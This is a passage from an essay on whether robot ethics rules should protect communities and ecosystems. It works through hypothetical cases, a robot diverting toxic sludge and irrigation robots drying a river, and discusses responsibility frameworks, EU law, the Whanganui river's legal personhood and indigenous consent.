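The last of these has a counterpart in moral philosophy. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) explains that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally banned intentionally killing an innocent person in all circumstances. Other philosophers think such a ban can have exceptions, especially when breaking it is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. Cook calls this position moderate deontology, though "threshold deontology" may be more common.

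Suppose a robot controls the gates on a river. The dam at an old mine bursts, sending toxic sludge toward a marsh. The robot can divert some or all of the sludge down a side channel, where a man is mending a fence. There is no time to warn him, and the robot can predict exactly what each option will do. Suppose also that the drafters of the weighing rule count a death as 1,000 points, a broken leg as 50, and each 1% of the marsh's wildlife permanently lost as 5.

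| Option | Harm to the man | Wildlife lost | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all the sludge down the channel | Dies | None | 1,000 |
| Send some of it down the channel | Breaks a leg | 10% | 100 |
| Leave the gates alone | None | 40% | 200 |

Suppose also that the drafters define a catastrophe as losing more than half the wildlife, and that the robot must prevent a catastrophe by choosing the option that does so with the least harm to people. The table below shows what the robot does in this case and in a worse one, where leaving the gates alone would destroy 90% of the wildlife.

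| Rule | 40% at risk | 90% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collective first | Sends all the sludge down the channel | The same |
| Individual first | Leaves the gates alone | The same |
| Weighing | Sends some of it down the channel | The same |
| Individual first, except in a catastrophe | Leaves the gates alone | Sends some of it down the channel |

The robot that puts the collective first kills the man to save all the wildlife, even though breaking his leg would have saved 90% of it. It would still kill him if breaking his leg would have saved 99%. This robot's reasoning has the same flaw as Giskard's, but uncertainty about the future can't excuse its choice.

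Putting the individual first has the opposite fault. Even if sending some of the sludge down the channel would only bruise the man, the robot would leave the gates alone and let 90% of the wildlife die. Taken strictly, this rule also leads towards the paralysis argument, so it would need to allow small risks and perhaps small injuries.

Weighing gives the most sensible result in both versions of the case, but it offers the man no firm protection. Suppose the sludge would completely destroy three such marshes, and the robot's only alternative were to send it all down the channel. The marshes would count for 1,500 points and the man for 1,000, so the robot would kill him. The drafters could raise the value of a life to 10,000 points, but the robot would then kill him to save 21 marshes, so a rule of this kind isn't a constraint.

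The exception for catastrophes keeps a firm limit in ordinary cases and relaxes it in extreme ones. It also means that a small change in the threat can greatly change how much harm the robot may do. When 49% of the wildlife is at risk, the robot may not even bruise the man, but at 51% it may break his leg. If the only way to save the marsh were to send all the sludge down the channel, the robot would even be allowed to kill him. Callicott would presumably object to that, and the drafters could rule it out by limiting the exception to injuries that heal.

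The jump matters more when the robot relies on a forecast. If its estimates are often wrong by ten percentage points, a predicted loss of 55% may turn out to be 45%, and the man's leg will have been broken to prevent a loss that would not have counted as a catastrophe. The drafters could require near certainty before the exception applied. That requirement would have stopped Giskard, but it would also rule out most action against harm that appears slowly, since forecasts over decades are rarely nearly certain.

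### A ban without a duty to rescue

So far, the robot has had a duty to prevent harm to the marsh as well as not to cause it. Suppose the drafters keep only the ban on causing harm. The robot didn't burst the dam, so leaving the gates alone would not break the rule about the marsh, while diverting the sludge would injure the man. The robot therefore leaves the gates alone under all four rules, even if 90% of the wildlife is at risk.

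With the same change, the Machines in Asimov's stories would have had no reason to override the First Law. They harmed their opponents to prevent a future harm to humanity, and they would no longer have had a duty to prevent it. Giskard would have had to stop the device, because the First Law would still have required him to save the people of Earth and the Zeroth Law would no longer have given him a reason not to.

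The drawback of this change is that a robot with no duty to rescue may let a marsh die when it could save it without hurting anyone. People can partly make up for this by giving robots protective jobs. Engineers built robots to kill starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, for example, and those robots don't need a general duty to save reefs. People would then decide which reefs to protect, which seems better than leaving each robot to look for ecosystems in trouble.

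The drafters would also have to define what counts as causing harm. If the robot's own digging had burst the dam, it should have to deal with the sludge, just as it would with a leak from its own fuel tank. If its normal job is to close the gates after a spill, leaving them open looks more like a failure that caused the damage than like standing aside.

The order of the rules still matters when a rescue would damage the marsh. Suppose the sludge is heading for the man, and the robot can save him only by opening a gate that diverts the sludge into the marsh. If the robot's ban on harming the marsh comes first, it must let him die. If the individual comes first and the robot has a duty to rescue people, it opens the gate.

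Real machine-safety rules generally contain no duty to rescue people either. At present, a robot's designers may program it to open the gate. A strict ban on damaging marshes would forbid this, even if the law ranked injury to people above damage to nature. The robot would injure nobody by standing still, so the two bans would not conflict and the ranking would not apply. The man would die even though the robot had obeyed every rule. To prevent this, the ban on damaging marshes would need an explicit exception for saving a life.

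## Who should judge harm to communities and ecosystems?

Somebody has to write the exception that lets a robot damage a marsh to save a life, and decide how much damage is too much in other cases. The robot could judge each case as it works, its manufacturer could settle the question before selling it, or a public body could set limits for all the robots in an area.

Suppose forty farms own 200 irrigation robots that take water from one river. The river's eels will die out if the flow falls too low in summer. The table compares what a robot, its manufacturer and a public river authority could do about this.

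| Task | Robot | Manufacturer | River authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a pump when an eel gets stuck in it | Within a second | Only by programming the robot beforehand | No |
| Know how much water all 200 robots take | Only if somebody sends it the figure | Only for its own models | Yes, if owners must report it |
| Compare the river with its state 30 years ago | Only if somebody supplies the records | Unlikely | Yes, if it kept records |
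| Decide how many eels to give up for more maize | No authority | No authority | Yes, within the law |

The robot is the best judge of anything that needs an immediate response. But even if better sensors let it learn everything about the river, it would have no right to decide for the valley's people whether eels matter more than maize.

### Rules for people instead of robots

In 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five rules called the EPSRC Principles of Robotics. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) object that Asimov's Laws give orders to robots as if robots were people. They address their own rules to the people who design, sell and use robots. They regard robots as tools, so they always hold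 one or more people responsible when a robot's actions break the law.

The fifth principle is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the British one for cars, which records a keeper for each vehicle. The designer and the user could still share the blame, for instance if a design fault and the user's modifications together caused a malfunction.

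The American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods made a similar proposal in 2009. Their alternative First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They argue that people make decisions knowing that others may demand an explanation and punish them if the explanation is bad, and that a robot can't take part in this process. They also want robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes on aircraft, so that investigators can find out what a robot was doing when something went wrong.

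These proposals work best when a particular machine goes wrong, but all 200 robots on the river may be working perfectly. A register would give the authority forty names, which would help it share out the water, but it wouldn't show that anyone listed had done anything wrong.

None of the five principles mentions communities or nature. The second does require people to design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing laws, which would include environmental law. But Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that existing law may need to develop, and that replacing human agency with robots may affect how people attribute responsibility.

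In *The New Laws of Robotics*, the law professor Frank Pasquale also addresses his rules to the people who build robots, but he considers wider harm. He notes that self-driving cars could prevent many thousands of deaths a year while putting hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. Asimov's Laws don't settle whether the lost jobs entitle a government to slow the cars' adoption.

Pasquale proposes four new laws:

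- Robots and AI should complement professionals, not replace them.
- They should not counterfeit humanity.
- They should not intensify arms races.
- They must always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

The first of these bears directly on communities, because Pasquale thinks meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. He would still let robots take over dangerous or degrading jobs, as long as the workers received fair compensation and help moving to other roles.

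Pasquale's proposal shows that a duty can fall on people and still cover harm to a community. But a robot's manufacturer couldn't fulfil that duty alone, because the employer that buys the robot decides whether to retrain the workers.

### The case for leaving it to public law

A serious objection to extended rules is that governments already have better ways to deal with these harms. Governments can ration river water, tax carbon, refuse planning permission for a warehouse and pay for retraining when a factory closes. They can also compensate the people who lose out, which no rule inside a robot can do.

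Public laws can also apply to damage regardless of its cause. For example, a law could require a farm to get a permit to drain a marsh, whether it uses robots, a tractor or workers with spades. A rule for robots alone would let the farm drain the marsh with a tractor instead. Smuha, who wants stronger protection against societal harm, partly agrees. She warns that treating a general problem as specific to AI may be counterproductive, and that broader remedies may sometimes work better.

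Robot developers also lack democratic authority. If a town council allows too many delivery robots, residents can complain at a public meeting and vote the councillors out, but they can't vote out a software team in another country. If that team decided how much old customs matter, its opinion would apply in every village that bought the robots, even where villagers disagreed with one another about those customs.

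Public bodies are also better able to assess the total damage. A river authority can consider the combined effects of robots, old diesel pumps, factories and a dry summer, then choose a cap or a charge. The contrast between American and German factory towns fits this view, because rules inside the robots would presumably not have addressed whatever caused it.

The argument about who should judge these harms is strong, but it doesn't show that anyone has made those judgments. The International Seabed Authority is still writing its rules for commercial mining, and the Environmental Liability Directive doesn't cover soil compacted by heavy machines. Even where a law exists, somebody has to notice the damage and enforce the law.

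### Why nobody sues

Smuha argues that European law relies too heavily on individuals going to court over harm to themselves. She gives three reasons why they may not do so, which she calls the *knowledge gap*, *threshold* and *egocentrism* problems. She developed these reasons for AI systems that handle data, but they also apply to the river.

Suppose the irrigation robots cost 5,000 households downstream €40 a year each, mostly through poorer fishing. The households would face a knowledge gap, since they may never learn the cause. A river that robots have lowered looks much like a river after a dry spring, and even a household that suspected the robots would find it hard to prove the connection.

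Each household's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. If suing costs €10,000, nobody will do it to recover €40 a year, even though the households together lose €200,000 a year.

The egocentrism problem arises when people accept a harmful practice because they gain something from it. The farms might offer free vegetables to any household that agrees not to complain. A family that accepts gives up only its own claim, but the river also matters to people who received nothing. Smuha's own example is a person who consents to a company's use of her data without caring that the company may use it to manipulate an election.

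The households could share the cost of a lawsuit by suing together. This would help with the threshold problem, but not if they didn't know about the robots or had already accepted the vegetables.

### Three tools from environmental law

Environmental law faced the same difficulties earlier, because pollution also spreads, accumulates and takes time to do visible damage. Smuha recommends three of its mechanisms for AI: public oversight, public monitoring and procedural rights.

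Smuha's main example of *public oversight* is the environmental impact assessment, which European law requires before projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. The public can comment before the authorities decide. If a similar rule covered the river, the farms would have to publish a forecast of how 200 robots would affect the flow and the eels before any robot started pumping. Smuha wants comparable assessments of how AI systems might affect democracy and the rule of law, with regular checks after the systems are in use.

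As a model for *public monitoring*, Smuha points to the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information on the state of the environment. A similar body could narrow the knowledge gap by recording how many robots work in each valley and comparing rivers with and without them. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests breaking it down into more concrete elements, as existing international indices do.

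The *procedural rights* come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty. People can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on certain decisions, and challenge unlawful ones in court. Smuha stresses that they need not show personal harm. National courts may still require a sufficient interest in the case, but recognised environmental groups normally qualify. Such a group could challenge the river authority's decision even if each household had lost only €40 and half of them had accepted vegetables.

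Smuha therefore answers the objection by calling for more public law, and she doesn't propose having the machine make the judgement. Robots would mainly supply evidence, such as pump records that an inspector could check.

She doesn't claim that environmental law is infallible, but her paper doesn't examine where it falls short. The European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that only about 37% of Europe's surface waters were in good ecological condition or better, after decades of assessments and monitoring. These safeguards may well have prevented worse damage, but a robot fleet could satisfy all of them and still harm a river.

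### How far does European law go?

Smuha was writing about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which gave the public no right to complain to the authorities. The final Act, adopted in 2024, lets anyone complain who has grounds to think somebody has broken its rules. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help against a system that harms society while following those rules.

The Act's opening article, which ETO AGORA reproduces, lists the environment and democracy among the things the law is meant to protect. The detailed duties are less consistent. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to property or the environment that the system directly or indirectly leads to. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

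Draft guidance from the European Commission describes what counts as serious harm. For property, the factors include its cultural significance and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A robot that knocked down an ancient shrine could therefore cause a serious incident partly because of what the shrine meant to people. Songs that children no longer learn are not property, so their loss wouldn't count as property damage. Harm to ecosystems generally has to be irreversible or long-lasting to count as serious.

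The duty to look for risks in advance is narrower than the duty to report harm. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) lists the same three subjects for EN 18228, the new standard that turns this duty into a procedure. A company might therefore have to report that its system had destroyed a marsh, even if it never had to consider that risk. A lawyer could dispute this, because the opening article mentions environmental protection as part of fundamental rights. But the duty also covers only risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce, which probably excludes risks that come from the number of pumps on a river.

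Most robots may not be subject to either duty, because the duties apply to high-risk systems and the July 2026 amendment took machinery out of that regime. AI used as a safety component in a town's water supply would still be covered, but only from 2 December 2027, the date Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives for such systems.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that it probably did. This could help claimants who know less about a product than its manufacturer does.

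But only individual people can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It doesn't cover property used solely for business. If defective harvesters ruined a commercial farm's soil, the farmer would have to rely on other laws, and nobody could use the directive to claim for damage to a public marsh.

Claims also expire ten years after the manufacturer puts the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Suppose a company sells defective spraying robots in 2030 and their chemical reaches a village well in 2045. A villager who became ill from the water could still sue, but the deadline to sue over a ruined garden would have passed in 2040.

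### When every system is lawful

All these laws are hardest to apply when nothing is defective and nobody breaks a rule. Even the AI Act's category for harm to "the collective interests of individuals", which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance, covers only acts that break European law.

In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that European law tends to miss effects that build up across a whole population because it focuses on illegal content, defects or identifiable harm to individuals. The analysis deals mainly with software that recommends, ranks or generates content. One recommendation does no harm, but a million that push people in the same direction might, even if each is lawful.

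An experiment that the agency cites shows how small influences can add up. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that the message led to about 340,000 additional votes, or one for every 180 people in the experiment. Voting isn't a harm, and the message was much simpler than a modern AI system, but the result makes it more plausible that a system could change a society while hardly affecting any one user. The agency's main concern is the effects on trade, and it acknowledges that evidence for them is still limited.

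Kommerskollegium compares the problem to chemical regulation. Early European laws dealt with particular substances and isolated hazards, but later laws had to consider people's repeated exposure to many chemicals at once. The comparison also applies to robots, because the pumps on the river could each have a valid permit and still kill the eels through their combined effect.

The agency wants regulators to recognise these risks, obtain better data and make fuller use of the laws they have, but it doesn't propose new legislation. Its own comparison suggests that this approach may not be enough, because the European Union dealt with the combined effects of chemicals partly by passing a major new law.

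### Who speaks for a river?

Public bodies can also neglect a river, especially if the farms provide most of the local jobs. New Zealand has tried to prevent this by giving one river, the Whanganui, its own representatives. The Māori tribes who live along the river had been seeking recognition of their relationship with it since the 1870s, and in 2017 Parliament made it a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua.

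Two guardians, who hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, act and speak for the river. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Both must act for the river, not for whoever nominated them. An advisory group supports them, and a wider strategy group includes tribes, local councils, and people with commercial, recreational and environmental interests. The government also provided a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

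The law describes the river as a living whole that includes "all its physical and metaphysical elements". It also sets out four values, including the tribes' inseparable connection with the river. Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must take its status and these values into account. Parliament didn't have to prove that a river has interests in the philosophers' sense, just as it can let a company sue without proving that the company has feelings.

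When a company applies to run a robot fleet, guardians like these could insist on a survey of the eels before the first robot arrived, argue for a lower limit on pumping, and go to court in the river's name if the authority ignored the law. Nobody would need to show a personal loss of €40, and neighbours who had accepted free vegetables couldn't give up the river's claim. The guardians would still need money and access to the robots' records to find out what was happening.

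The Whanganui's guardians, however, have no general veto over what people do with the river. The law left existing private property rights and water permits in place, including those of a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the headwaters. A similar law might let a robot fleet keep all its pumps if it already had permits when the river gained its guardians.

Guardians also have to decide what is good for the river, and they may disagree or make mistakes. Asimov's robots had a similar problem with humanity, but the guardians' problem is less severe because people can point to a river and measure its flow, and the guardians have to explain their decisions to others. A guardian for a language or a town would have a much harder job.

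### Asking a community first

People can speak for themselves, so a community may need a right to be heard more than it needs a guardian. International standards go further for Indigenous peoples. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments should consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before approving projects that affect their lands or resources.

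Free, prior and informed consent would place several demands on a company that wanted to run robots on an Indigenous community's river. For consent to be free, the company couldn't threaten to close the local clinic if people refused. It would also have to get consent before the robots started pumping, and people would first need to know how many robots were coming, what might happen to the river in a bad year and who could switch the machines off. If they agreed to 20 robots, the company would have to ask again before bringing 200.

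Governments disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and some governments read it as requiring them to seek consent but not necessarily to get it. In a 2007 case brought by the Saramaka people, however, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname must obtain their consent for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

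Consent also doesn't remove disagreements inside a community. The people who negotiate may be older men who own boats, while the women who process the fish or the teenagers who want other jobs have little say. Kukathas's worry about giving groups power over their members applies here. Today's members can't consent for people born in 2080, so an approval that expires unless renewed would be fairer than a permanent one.

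Most communities have no comparable right. A Michigan car town can object to a new factory building through the planning system, but it can't normally stop the factory from buying robots. Silicon Valley Robotics' *The 5 Laws of Robotics* suggests appointing robot ombudspeople to liaise between the public, policymakers and the industry. They could pass on complaints that nobody else was collecting, but a town might reasonably want more than a way to complain.

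Asking a community before the robots arrive can also reveal harm that a survey of the river would miss. Suppose people on the river spend three weeks each autumn trapping eels, and this is when grandparents teach children the old names for the river's bends and pools. An engineer looking at the flow data would have no reason to treat those weeks differently. But if the community consented on the condition that the pumps stop for those weeks, the robots could comply simply by checking the date.
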